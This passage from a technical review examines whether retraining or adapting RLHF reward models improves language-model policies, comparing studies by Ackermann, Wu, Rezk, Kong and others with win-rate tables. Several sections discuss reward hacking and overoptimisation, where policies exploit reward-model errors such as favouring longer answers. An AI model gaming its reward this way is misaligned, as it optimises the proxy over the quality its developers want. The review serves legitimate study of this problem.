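The gain doesn't depend on the Skywork model. When GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the pairs and judged the results, PPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 57.0% of comparisons, compared with 62.9% for two rounds and 70.4% for three. In a longer run with the gold model, the win rate rose to 74.4% after four rounds and 74.9% after five. Three rounds took only 653 minutes of computing, compared with 549 for PPO, because retraining the reward model is much faster than generating text for PPO.

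### What caused the gain?

The full method differs from PPO in the reward model, the reset and the KL reference. Ackermann and colleagues separated these changes in experiments with Pythia 1B on summarization, running one seed per version.

| Version | Reward model | KL penalty measured from | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Original | Starting policy | 59.6% |
| PPO with reset | Original | Starting policy | 60.0% |
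| PPO with new KL reference | Original | Policy at the last switch | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | Retrained with weights | Policy at the last switch | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | Retrained with weights | Policy at the last switch | 71.7% |

A control that moved the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gained 7.9 points, compared with 9.0 for two rounds of the full method and 12.1 for three. Ackermann and colleagues don't say how many times the control moved the reference, so either comparison could be the fair one.

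The remaining 1.1 or 4.2 points may be noise. If single runs vary as much as the three seeds in the main experiment did, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 4 points. That may overstate the noise here, because those seeds also differed in their starting policies and labelled pairs.

Updating the reference loosens the penalty, because the policy can move the same distance again from each new reference. Weakening the penalty while keeping the starting policy as the reference doesn't work as well. Ackermann and colleagues tried several penalty strengths for PPO and found one that beat their default, but none matched the full method, even at equal KL divergence.

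The size of the weights is another reason to doubt that they caused the improvement. To stop a few pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raised every weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of e^50 into e^0.05, or about 1.05, and a ratio of e^−50 into about 0.95. They describe this as roughly a geometric mean of the per-token ratios, but for two answers of 106 tokens each, an exact geometric mean would need a power of about 0.005.

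The main experiments flattened the weights even more. The denominator there was 0.9 times the pair's probability under the starting policy plus 0.1 times its probability under the current one. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 10, and raising it to the power of 0.001 gives a weight of at most 1.002. Pairs that the policy now strongly favours thus counted at most 0.2% more than in ordinary training. In the line-fitting example, weights like these would leave the line sloping upwards.

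If the weights caused the gain, stronger weights should have changed it. Ackermann and colleagues tried four exponents without the mixture, running each once for two rounds. PPO scored 64.4% in the same test.

| Exponent | Weight of a pair with a ratio of e^50 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.05 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.16 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.65 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 4.48 | 72.2% |

All four beat PPO, but the win rate shows no trend as the weights grow. More frequent retraining didn't help either. In theory, the reward model should be retrained after every policy update, but switching every 100,000 samples gave better final policies than switching every 50,000 or 25,000. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the value network needs time to recover from each reset, which is plausible and would hide any benefit of fresher weights.

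Retraining the reward model could also help without correcting for drift. A second reward model trained on the same labels makes somewhat different mistakes, so the exploits a policy learned against the first may not work against the second. McKinney and colleagues saw a similar benefit from averaging five reward networks. Ackermann and colleagues don't report the natural control, which would retrain the reward model with equal weights and move the KL reference in the same way.

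They also don't report whether the corrected language reward models were more accurate on the policy's current responses. They measured that only in a toy task, where the policy picks a point in a square and the true reward is a bumpy surface. The reward model was a network with four hidden units, too simple to fit the surface, and the weights were not flattened. As PPO went on, the reward model became less accurate on the current policy's choices, and the true reward rose early and then fell. Retraining with weights restored the accuracy, and the policy came close to the best possible reward in three rounds. The toy task shows that the theory can work with unflattened weights, but the language experiments used very different weights.

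Measuring accuracy in the language experiments would have taken little extra work, since the gold model could have ranked pairs of the policy's current responses. Both reward models would need to be tested on the same responses, because moving the KL reference can itself change a reward model's accuracy.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) explains how a policy can end up where the reward model is more accurate, without any change to the reward model. Suppose a reward model gives very different scores to two nearly identical responses. If small changes to a response rarely change its true quality by much, at least one of the scores must be wrong. A policy on a narrow peak in the reward model's scores writes many such pairs, while a policy on a broad plateau writes few. In the paper's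 summarization experiments, moving the KL reference led policies to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate.

Penalising sharpness directly worked better still, and it had higher win rates than an ordinary KL penalty when judged by a GPT model. The supporting proof assumes a simplified policy whose actions follow a normal distribution. The proof also doesn't rule out wrong scores across a broad, flat region of the reward, such as when a reward model overrates every long answer by the same amount.

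### Pseudo-labels from the policy's own responses

Importance weighting can only emphasise responses that the starting policy already wrote. Lang, Huang and Li (2024) add responses from the trained policy in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*. After a first round of PPO, they sample ten responses to each instruction from the trained policy, and a second language model groups those that mean the same thing. If at least half fall into one group, they make a new pair with the group's highest-scoring response as the winner and a random response from outside the group as the loser. They retrain the reward model on the human and synthetic pairs together, then train a fresh copy of the starting policy against it.

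This design is close to a retraining test, because any improvement has to come from a policy that restarts training. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the method won 50.2% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model on the 805 AlpacaFarm instructions, while PPO won 46.8%. A language model judged those comparisons. When people provided the labels and judged the comparisons, the method won 57.4% and PPO won 55.1%. The method also led by 3 points on a set of 100 instructions and by 5 points on a set of 80, or about three and four instructions respectively.

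Lang and colleagues also compared ways of making the synthetic pairs, checking the labels against the simulated annotator that judged the policies.

| Source of the synthetic labels | Label accuracy | Policy win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The policy judges two of its own responses | 52% | 46.0% |
| Largest group wins, with no minimum size | 55% | 48.7% |
| The original reward model ranks two responses | 56% | 48.9% |
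| Largest group wins, if it holds at least half | 59% | 50.2% |

More accurate labels went with better policies in every case. This is some evidence that accuracy matters, although it concerns the accuracy of the new labels and not of the retrained reward model. Even labels with 56% or 59% accuracy helped, which is surprising because guessing would give 50%. Length is one possible reason. The winning responses in the synthetic pairs averaged 510 characters and the losing ones 449, and the policy trained on them wrote longer answers. If the judge also favoured longer answers, that preference may explain some of the gain.

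Ackermann and colleagues tested the method as a rival to their own and got much worse results.

| Task and policy | PPO | Reward Learning on Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 57.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 72.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 23.6% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 60.8% |

The method did worse than PPO in three of the four comparisons. The first row averages three seeds, but the method's standard deviation there was 9.7 points, so some of those runs may have matched PPO. The other rows are single runs. Ackermann and colleagues had to write their own version of the method because they could not find a public implementation, although the original paper links to code.

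The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. The method assumes that the most common meaning among ten responses is the best one. That makes sense for a factual question, but ten summaries of the same post may share a meaning and differ mainly in how well they express it. Lang and colleagues found that open-ended instructions tended to fail the agreement threshold. Ackermann and colleagues also limited chat answers to 106 tokens, so policies could gain little by writing longer answers. Their policies were much smaller too, and a weaker policy's most common answer may have been wrong more often.

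### MetaRM and the spread of scores

MetaRM also uses unlabelled responses from the current policy, but without estimating which is better. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, and Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe it in more detail in *MetaRM*. Both papers report that as PPO goes on, the reward model's scores for different responses to the same prompt move closer together. MetaRM is meant to spread them out again.

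For k responses to one prompt, with scores r1 to rk, it measures the spread as

J = (2/k²) · sum over all pairs of σ(|ri − rj|)

Each training step first nudges the reward model's parameters in the direction that increases J on the current policy's responses. At the nudged parameters, it computes the ordinary loss on a batch of human comparisons and finds the change that would reduce it. It then applies that change to the parameters from before the nudge. This favours learning from the human labels that also helps the reward model separate the policy's new responses.

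This targets the score gaps that Razin and colleagues found to affect the speed of learning, but it doesn't ensure that the better response gets the higher score. A reward model could score two new responses differently because of length or formatting and still fit all the human comparisons.

Dou and colleagues ran several rounds of MetaRM and PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. After each round, people compared the new policy's responses to 100 prompts with those of the starting policy. The table shows the percentages of wins and losses; the rest were ties.

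| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 won, 20 lost | 44 won, 17 lost | 54 won, 30 lost |
| 2 | 63 won, 9 lost | 65 won, 8 lost | 57 won, 31 lost |
| 3 | 72 won, 6 lost | 69 won, 2 lost | 63 won, 22 lost |
| 4 | 68 won, 5 lost | 65 won, 12 lost | 77 won, 16 lost |
| 5 | – | – | 69 won, 19 lost |

Quality rose for three or four rounds and then fell. Each fall was small for a test of 100 prompts, but quality fell in all three tasks, and GPT-4's verdicts peaked in the same rounds. On the dialogue data, the reward model's score kept rising in the fourth round, so MetaRM seems to delay overoptimisation without preventing it. Dou and colleagues say they still need GPT-4 or people to know when to stop.

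Held-out accuracy would not have revealed these changes in the policy. On human comparisons held out from the original dataset, the accuracy curves for the MetaRM rounds were close to the curve for ordinary training. The policy improved a great deal between the first and third rounds while accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy gave no sign that the policy would get worse in the last round. However, Dou and colleagues don't report accuracy on the policy's new responses.

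Human judges preferred MetaRM's best round to ordinary PPO by 58% to 18% on harmlessness, 67% to 5% on helpfulness and 54% to 27% on summaries. These margins overstate the method's advantage, because Wang, Zheng and colleagues picked the best round after seeing the verdicts for every round, and that policy had been through three or four rounds of PPO. In the first round, MetaRM's reward curve nearly coincided with that of ordinary PPO. A fairer comparison would give ordinary PPO the same number of rounds with a reward model retrained without MetaRM's correction, but the published comparisons don't include this. The researchers call their evaluation incomplete and less than rigorous.

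### Reward models that update throughout training

In 2026, several groups went further and updated the reward model throughout training. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) use a reward model that takes in both the text and the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy produces each token. After each policy update, they retrain the small part of the reward model that turns its features into a score, using the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as winner and loser. The underlying language model stays frozen, so retraining takes little compute.

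The method raised the win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 points compared with an ordinary frozen reward model under RLOO, a relative of GRPO. Corrected for length, the gain was 2.9 to 6.1 points, so longer answers account for some of the uncorrected gain. The win rate on summaries rose by 6.3 points. These figures combine the effects of the hidden states and the updates. The updates add no outside information about quality, because the reward model itself labels which answers are better and worse. If it overrates bad answers, each update will make it more confident in that error.

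*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by using tasks where a program can check the final result. A generative reward model judges each step the policy takes. The policy's reward is the checked outcome plus the average of those judgements, and the reward model is rewarded for judgements that agree with this total. The paper compares a frozen reward model with an updated one and, unusually, measures both the reward model's accuracy and the policy's success. In the coding tasks, the reward model writes tests for the policy's programs, and its accuracy is the share of those tests that are correct.

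| Task | Reward model accuracy, frozen | Reward model accuracy, updated | Policy success, frozen | Policy success, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a computer | 86.0% | 88.7% | 48.3% | 49.6% |
| Text-based game | 47.0% | 52.4% | 51.1% | 55.6% |
| Coding, LiveBench | 27.8% | 73.3% | 38.8% | 40.0% |
| Coding, LiveCodeBench | 35.7% | 81.4% | 31.4% | 31.7% |
| Coding, CodeContests | 43.8% | 86.0% | 25.8% | 26.5% |

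Updating the reward model improved both its accuracy and the policy's success in every row, but larger gains in accuracy didn't always bring larger gains in success. In the text game, accuracy rose by 5.4 points and policy success by 4.5. In coding, accuracy rose by more than 40 points and policy success by about one point or less. A correct test doesn't necessarily show whether a program works, and the share of cases in which the tests could show this rose by only 12 to 21 points. The checked outcome also limits how much a bad reward model can hurt the policy, and therefore how much a better one can help. Most of the policy differences are also small relative to the number of tasks. The gain in computer use amounts to about three tasks out of 230.

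Other work extends the idea to different kinds of reward. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) periodically updates a robot's reward model on the policy's latest attempts. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) similarly updates rubrics, the written criteria that a language model uses to grade answers. It retrains the rubric writer on pairs of answers that the current criteria fail to separate correctly, and reports fewer cases in which the policy's answers all score alike and give it nothing to learn from.

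## When a reward model is adapted to a new language, user or environment, does the policy improve?

Policies often improve when developers optimise them against a reward model from another domain. It is harder to tell whether adapting the reward model helps, because few studies measure both its accuracy and the policy's quality before and after adaptation. In those that do, the two sometimes change in opposite directions.

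### DIAL's gains in accuracy

Wu and Choudhury's method, DIAL, needs no target labels. Its critic estimates the Wasserstein distance between source and target embeddings by turning each embedding into a number and making the source average as far above the target average as it can. A penalty limits how steeply the critic's output can change, because otherwise the critic could widen the gap just by multiplying its outputs. The body of the network learns to minimise

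source loss + λ · estimated distance

The source loss is the usual loss on the labelled comparisons, λ is 0.01, and the critic gets three updates for each update of the network.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on a language model with 2 billion parameters in four kinds of transfer. The first three rows show accuracy on target pairs, and the last shows the rank correlation with human essay scores.

| Transfer | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
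|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.66 |
| Formal text to ordinary Reddit posts | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.73 |
| Ten labelled examples to a full safety dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.00 |
| Fragments of argument to full essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.86 |

In the first transfer, DIAL did as well as a reward model trained on target labels, and in the next two it closed about half the gap. But all three transfers were designed so that the source and target preferences were the same. The Korean, Thai and Chinese answers were machine translations of English ones and kept the original readers' preferences. The formal posts were rewritten Reddit posts, and the ten examples came from the target dataset.

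The essays were a harder test because they had 200 to 600 words, while the labelled fragments had 10 to 100. DIAL closed only 14% of the gap on the essays. Two simpler methods, which trained the model to predict text as well as preferences, had slightly higher rank correlations than DIAL (0.562 and 0.558), though differences that small could be noise.

A reward model with aligned features can still learn the wrong preference. In Wu and Choudhury's example, a model learns "not fruit" from lists where the odd one out is a vegetable. A policy optimised against that reward would pick a vegetable from every target list and always be wrong. In their related experiment with 20 pairings of food categories, DIAL raised average accuracy from 32% to 56%, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the odd item in those lists could come from any of four other categories, so the experiment didn't test the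 case they were worried about.

Wu and Choudhury didn't train a policy in any of the four transfers. If the reward models' errors were independent normal noise, the rise in accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% across languages would make best-of-n sampling about 31% more effective, but nobody has tested whether it does.

Their only policy experiment was about drift during training. It used XSTest, a set of prompts that tests whether a language model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process". The true reward was whether the policy correctly complied or refused. A larger language model judged which it had done. They trained a 2-billion-parameter policy on 227 prompts for 20 epochs of PPO. After each epoch, they sampled one response per prompt and used DIAL to adapt the reward model to those responses.

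Over three seeds, the policy trained with DIAL improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than one trained against a fixed reward model. The DIAL runs also used learning rates that halved every five epochs, but Wu and Choudhury found that this schedule didn't help the runs with a fixed reward model. They don't report whether adaptation made the reward model more accurate on the policy's responses, so something other than higher accuracy may have improved the policy.

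### Reward models in a foreign language

A multilingual reward model can also be used in a new language without adaptation. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested this for summaries in six languages. They trained one reward model per language on human ratings of single summaries, then used each one to optimise summaries in every language. PaLM-2-L or GPT-4 compared the results with summaries from the starting policy.

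The table compares the English reward model with the model trained on the target language. Policy quality is the win rate against the starting policy under best-of-64 sampling.

| Target language | Accuracy, own-language model | Accuracy, English model | PaLM-2-L win rate, own | PaLM-2-L win rate, English | GPT-4 win rate, own | GPT-4 win rate, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.0% | 62.2% | 52.3% | 56.4% | 49.0% | 52.6% |
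| Spanish | 72.3% | 67.9% | 62.4% | 66.1% | 59.8% | 62.7% |
| Russian | 65.7% | 66.3% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 63.0% | 70.2% |
| Turkish | 73.2% | 66.5% | 60.4% | 67.2% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| Vietnamese | 71.3% | 70.8% | 58.0% | 63.1% | 56.5% | 62.1% |

On average, the English reward model was 4.0 points less accurate than the own-language models, but its win rate was 5.4 points higher as judged by PaLM-2-L and 3.9 points higher as judged by GPT-4. A developer who chose a reward model by accuracy would have picked the worse one for four of the five languages. Across all six reward models, Kendall's τ between accuracy and win rate averaged 0.1, so the more accurate of two reward models also had the higher win rate only about 55% of the time.

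One reason may be how Wu and colleagues measured accuracy. The ratings were of single summaries, so accuracy was the share of summaries that the model correctly classified as good or bad. If the English model scored every German summary a little too high, it would misclassify many of them but still rank them in the right order, which is all that best-of-64 uses. Pairwise accuracy would have been a fairer test and might have predicted the win rates better.

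Wu and colleagues suggest a different explanation. A German reward model may learn to score particular German words highly, and a German policy can exploit that by using them. An English reward model gives high scores to different words, which a German policy rarely writes. In support, they predicted each model's scores from word counts alone. The counts explained 65% of the variation when a model scored text in its own language and 63% when it scored text in another, a difference too small to be strong evidence.

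The English reward model may also have been better because it was trained on 14,031 rated summaries, while the others were trained on 7,679 to 8,741. If using a foreign reward model helped in itself, it should have helped with English summaries too. But for English summaries under best-of-64, PaLM-2-L preferred none of the five foreign models to the English one, and GPT-4 preferred only the Turkish one.

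Human judges didn't clearly confirm the English model's advantage. For Spanish summaries chosen by best-of-n, the Spanish model won 69.0% of comparisons and the English model won 67.4%. Under PPO, the English model won more often, 65.9% to 62.7%. Neither difference is significant, because there were only 100 comparisons per model for best-of-n and 250 for PPO. The human results do show that reward models transfer between languages, because nearly every one improved on the starting policy.

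The choice of optimiser also mattered. When GPT-4 judged the German summaries, the Vietnamese reward model ranked last of the six under best-of-64, with a win rate of 45.2%, and first under PPO, with 60.5%. Its accuracy on German was 63.0% in both cases.

Accuracy was more useful for dialogue, where the reward models differed more. The Russian model was trained on only 2,627 comparisons, compared with 22,076 for the English model. Its accuracy on Russian dialogue was 64.4%, compared with 76.3% for the English model, and its best-of-64 win rate was 52.5%, compared with 59.6%. As in the earlier experiments, accuracy was enough to identify a clearly inferior reward model but not to rank similar ones.

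Wu and colleagues also tried translating the labelled summaries and training a new reward model on the translations. Under best-of-64, this gave an average win rate of 57.5%, compared with 58.8% when they used the original reward model directly. Translation errors may explain the difference.

They found no sign of overoptimisation, but they didn't optimise the policies very far. Best-of-64 corresponds to a KL divergence of 3.2, and the PPO policies for summaries ended at 4.4 or less. The PPO policies for Russian summaries reached at most 0.15, so their win rates are weak evidence about the reward models.

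### Adapting to individual users

A reward model can also be adapted to one person, using a few of that person's choices. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, compared several ways of doing this. Training a separate policy for each user would be too expensive, so they used reward-guided decoding, which leaves the policy unchanged and adjusts its choice of each token:

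score = log π(token) + λ · R(text so far, with the token added)

The policy proposes its likeliest next tokens, and the system picks the one with the highest score. Here λ controls the optimisation pressure.

The researchers first measured what they call policy accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which this combined score ranks the user's preferred response higher. This is closer than ordinary accuracy to how the system generates text, but it still measures the ranking of existing responses, not the quality of new ones. On a summary dataset with 31 new users, Kendall's τ between the two kinds of accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, depending on policy size. Each figure is based on only about eight reward models, so the true correlation could be much higher or lower.

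Four of the adapted models were more accurate than a shared model trained on everyone's choices. The most accurate of them, PAL, doesn't work with reward-guided decoding, so it has no policy accuracy. Of the other three, only LoRE also had higher policy accuracy than the shared model.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Policy accuracy across three policies |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all users | 73.7% | 59–60% |
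| LoRE | 82.6% | 81% |
| MPU | 76.8% | 50–55% |
| MPU-Avg | 77.8% | 53% |

LoRE learns a small set of basic reward functions and combines them to suit each user, while the two MPU models give each user a separate small network. When the reward was combined with the policy's own probabilities, adaptation still produced a gain for LoRE, but the MPU models' gain became a loss, although their results varied considerably between runs.

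To measure the text itself, Rezk and colleagues built a dataset in which the policy writes a title for a researcher's abstract. They compared each title with the researcher's own using ROUGE-1, which scores the word overlap between two texts from 0 to 100. These are some of the results for a 7-billion-parameter policy.

| Guidance | Reward model accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.5 |
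| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| Shared reward model, averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 38.9 |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| PReF, another personalised model | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| Similar examples from the user, placed in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The shared model and LoRE differed by 19 points in accuracy, but the titles generated with them were equally close to the real ones. Rezk and colleagues conclude that accuracy doesn't predict the quality of generated text.

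However, the scores of these two models were within 0.03 points of each other for all four sizes of policy, which suggests that neither reward changed the text much. The researchers chose λ separately for each model, partly by its ROUGE-1 score, which could have favoured values too small to have much effect. An experiment in which the reward has so little influence on the policy can't show whether accuracy matters when the reward has more.

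The two shared models are more informative, because neither kind of accuracy predicted that one of them would do worse than no guidance. They were almost equally accurate, but averaging the reward over tokens lowered ROUGE-1 by 7 points, to well below the score with no guidance. With the smallest policy, the averaged model had the highest policy accuracy of all the reward models (79%) but still scored 9 points below no guidance.

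The paper also shows why it is risky to judge a policy with the reward model that guided it. The first shared model scored the titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, yet their ROUGE-1 against the real titles was only half a point higher. ROUGE-1 has limits too, because a user might like a title that shares few words with their own.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) is one of the few studies to test several levels of optimisation pressure. It used four general-purpose reward models, none adapted to the user, to choose among up to 64 responses, and again measured quality by overlap with real text. On three datasets of long answers, all four models ended at or below the score of a single random response. On a dataset of scholarly text, one model's score fell by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models did better on explanations of recommendations, but the best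 achieved at most 23% of the improvement that always choosing the best response would have given.

These results show why someone might adapt a reward model to each user, but they don't show that a more accurate adapted model will produce better text. Ma and colleagues also found only weak correlations for personal preferences. *P-Check* (Seo, 2026) found a more encouraging result. Its reward model writes a checklist for each user, which improved both reward accuracy and the text generated with the model.

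### Robots in unfamiliar surroundings

In robotics, a reward model may be used in a new environment instead of for a new user. Wang, Fang and Hager (2024), in *Adapting Image-based RL Policies via Predicted Rewards*, trained a policy and a reward model together in simulation, where the true reward was available. They then froze the reward model and used its predictions to fine-tune the policy on the same task in an environment that looked different.

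They expected the visual change to affect the reward model less than the policy. A policy's mistakes accumulate, because one bad action leads to an unfamiliar state where the next action may be worse. Some reward errors, however, are harmless. In a walking task, the predicted rewards in the new surroundings were roughly a scaled and shifted version of the true ones, and scaling and shifting rewards in this way doesn't change which policy is best.

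The hardest simulated test replaced the background with moving video. These are the average true rewards over four seeds.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning an object with a finger | 151 | 193 |
| Balancing a pole | 303 | 860 |
| Swinging a pole upright | 376 | 510 |
| Standing | 849 | 904 |
| Walking | 377 | 560 |
| Running | 171 | 154 |

Fine-tuning on the predicted reward helped in five of these tasks and in five of six tasks with an easier background. On a real robot arm, it raised the success rate from 52% (13 of 25 attempts) to 68% (17 of 25).

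Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in the running task to errors in the predicted reward, and warn that fine-tuning after a large visual change can make the policy worse. That is plausible, but a fall of 17 points is weak evidence, because the standard deviations were 40 before and 45 after. A second experiment changed the colours, background and camera position by increasing amounts. The improvement grew to about 70% at the second-highest level of distraction. At the highest level, where the reward model was less accurate, the policy still improved, but by less.

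In that experiment, the policies' true reward, averaged over four tasks, rose quickly in the first 10,000 steps of fine-tuning and levelled off by 50,000. It didn't fall later, as it would with overoptimisation. But Wang and colleagues tested an unadapted reward model in a new domain, so their results don't measure the effect of adapting it.

### Rewards for imagined videos

Another approach replaces the robot's surroundings with a video model that predicts what would happen if the robot took a given action. A reward model scores the predicted video, so the robot doesn't have to try every option. But the video may show a secure grasp when the real robot would drop the object.

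In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such errors matter. For each starting position, they had an existing sequence of actions and four alternatives, and the reward model scored an imagined video of each. They used the highest-scoring sequence as a training example, and the policy learned to imitate what actually happened when the robot carried out those actions in simulation.

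In 384 test positions, the reward model replaced the existing sequence 310 times, and 219 of the replacements were worse. The average quality of the chosen sequences still rose from 0.444 to 0.460, because the 91 good replacements gained more in total than the bad ones lost. Policies trained on the chosen sequences succeeded in 74.2% of attempts, compared with 73.3% for policies trained on the existing ones. A reward model can therefore improve the policy slightly even when most of its replacements are worse, provided its mistakes are small.

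Kong and colleagues then added an auditor, a second model trained to detect sequences that score highly in imagination but perform badly when executed. They accepted a replacement only if its predicted advantage was large enough and the auditor classified it as safe. These checks raised the success rate to 76.3%. The average quality of the chosen sequences in the test positions stayed at 0.460, so even a measure based on real executions didn't predict the policy's improvement.

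The paper also reports both accuracy and policy results for three versions of the reward model, which is close to the comparison a developer would want. The simplest version learned to predict only an overall score. The others also learned to predict either two or five aspects of quality, such as progress and safety.

| Version | Accuracy on pairs | Policy success, with auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score only | 56.9% | 74.6% |
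| With two aspects | 57.5% | 75.4% |
| With five aspects | 57.8% | 76.3% |

More accurate versions of the reward model produced better policies. But the extra aspects also gave the auditor more information, so accuracy may not explain all of the improvement. Optimization pressure was also weak, because the reward model only chose among five sequences and the policy couldn't search for others that the reward model overrated.

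### Pseudo-labels and a stronger teacher

Karouzos and colleagues trained policies on labelled source data and tested them in a target domain, moving from summaries of Reddit posts to news summaries and from engineering questions to cooking questions. They first trained each policy to imitate good responses (supervised fine-tuning). For PPO and GRPO, they then optimised it against a reward model. In the adapted version, they used a larger teacher model's responses both as examples for fine-tuning and as the preferred responses in the comparisons that trained the reward model.

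The adapted policies usually did much better in the target domain, but most of the improvement came before the reward model was used. The table shows how often a language model preferred the policy's response to a human-written one in the target domain. Some figures are calculated from the source-domain win rate and the reported gap.

| Policy and target task | Training data | After fine-tuning | After GRPO |
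|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news summaries | Source | 36.1% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, news summaries | Pseudo-labels | 83.4% | 80.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B, news summaries | Source | 39.0% | 42.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B, news summaries | Pseudo-labels | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B, cooking questions | Source | 64.4% | 58.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B, cooking questions | Pseudo-labels | 66.7% | 65.1% |

In all three cases, the policy optimised against the adapted reward model scored slightly lower than the policy that had only imitated the teacher. PPO lowered OLMo's score from 70.5% to 60.9% on news summaries and raised it from 66.7% to 68.5% on cooking questions. Anyone who compared only the final policies would have credited the adapted reward model with gains that came from imitation.

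The pseudo-labels may explain this. The teacher's response won every pair, so the reward model could learn simply to recognise the teacher's style. That is little help once the policy writes like the teacher, because the reward model was not trained on any comparisons between two responses in that style. It could have very high accuracy on held-out pseudo-labels and still be unable to tell the policy's better answers from its worse ones.

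The unadapted reward models also had mixed effects, improving news summaries but making answers to cooking questions worse. The policies trained against them started out weaker and had more room to improve, so the table doesn't show which reward model was better. Showing this would require optimising the same fine-tuned policy against both, which the paper doesn't do in any of its training settings.

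Pseudo-labelling also made the policies' responses to the same prompt less varied. This may limit further optimisation, since best-of-n and GRPO both depend on differences between responses. The win rates may overstate the quality of the adapted policies if the judge has similar preferences to the teacher.

### The results side by side

The table includes one method from the previous section, off-policy corrected reward modelling, which adapts the reward model to the policy's own drift. A dash marks a missing figure. Changes are relative to the unadapted reward model unless otherwise noted in the row.

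| Study | Shift | Change in accuracy | Change in policy | Pressure | Did the gain hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Choudhury, four transfers | New language, style or length, or very few labels | +3 to +8 points; +0.05 in rank correlation for essays | – | None | Unknown |
| Wu and Choudhury, XSTest | Policy drift | – | Higher true reward | PPO, 20 epochs | Policy improved, but accuracy unknown |
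| Wu and colleagues, English model compared with own-language models | New language, no adaptation | −4.0 points | +5.4 points in win rate (PaLM-2-L) | Best-of-64 | Reversed: the less accurate model did better |
| Rezk and colleagues, LoRE on summaries | New users | +8.9 points | +21 to +22 points in policy accuracy; text not judged | Reward-guided decoding | Held, on a ranking test |
| Rezk and colleagues, MPU on summaries | New users | +3.1 points | −5 to −9 points in policy accuracy; text not judged | Reward-guided decoding | Reversed, on a ranking test |
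| Rezk and colleagues, LoRE on titles | New users | −19.4 points | No change in ROUGE-1 | Reward-guided decoding, probably weak | No gain to test |
| Seo | New users | Improved | Improved | – | Held |
| Wang and colleagues, compared with no fine-tuning | New visual surroundings, no adaptation | – | Better in 10 of 12 tasks | Reinforcement learning | Shrank under the largest shift |
| Kong and colleagues, five aspects compared with overall score | Imagined to real outcomes | +0.9 points | +1.7 points in success rate | Best of five, then imitation | Held |
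| Karouzos and colleagues, compared with fine-tuning alone | New topic and style | – | −1.6 to −3.2 points in win rate | GRPO | Unknown; optimisation added nothing |
| Ackermann and colleagues, summaries with Pythia 1B | Policy drift | – | +8.5 points in win rate | PPO, two rounds | Policy improved, but the cause is unclear |
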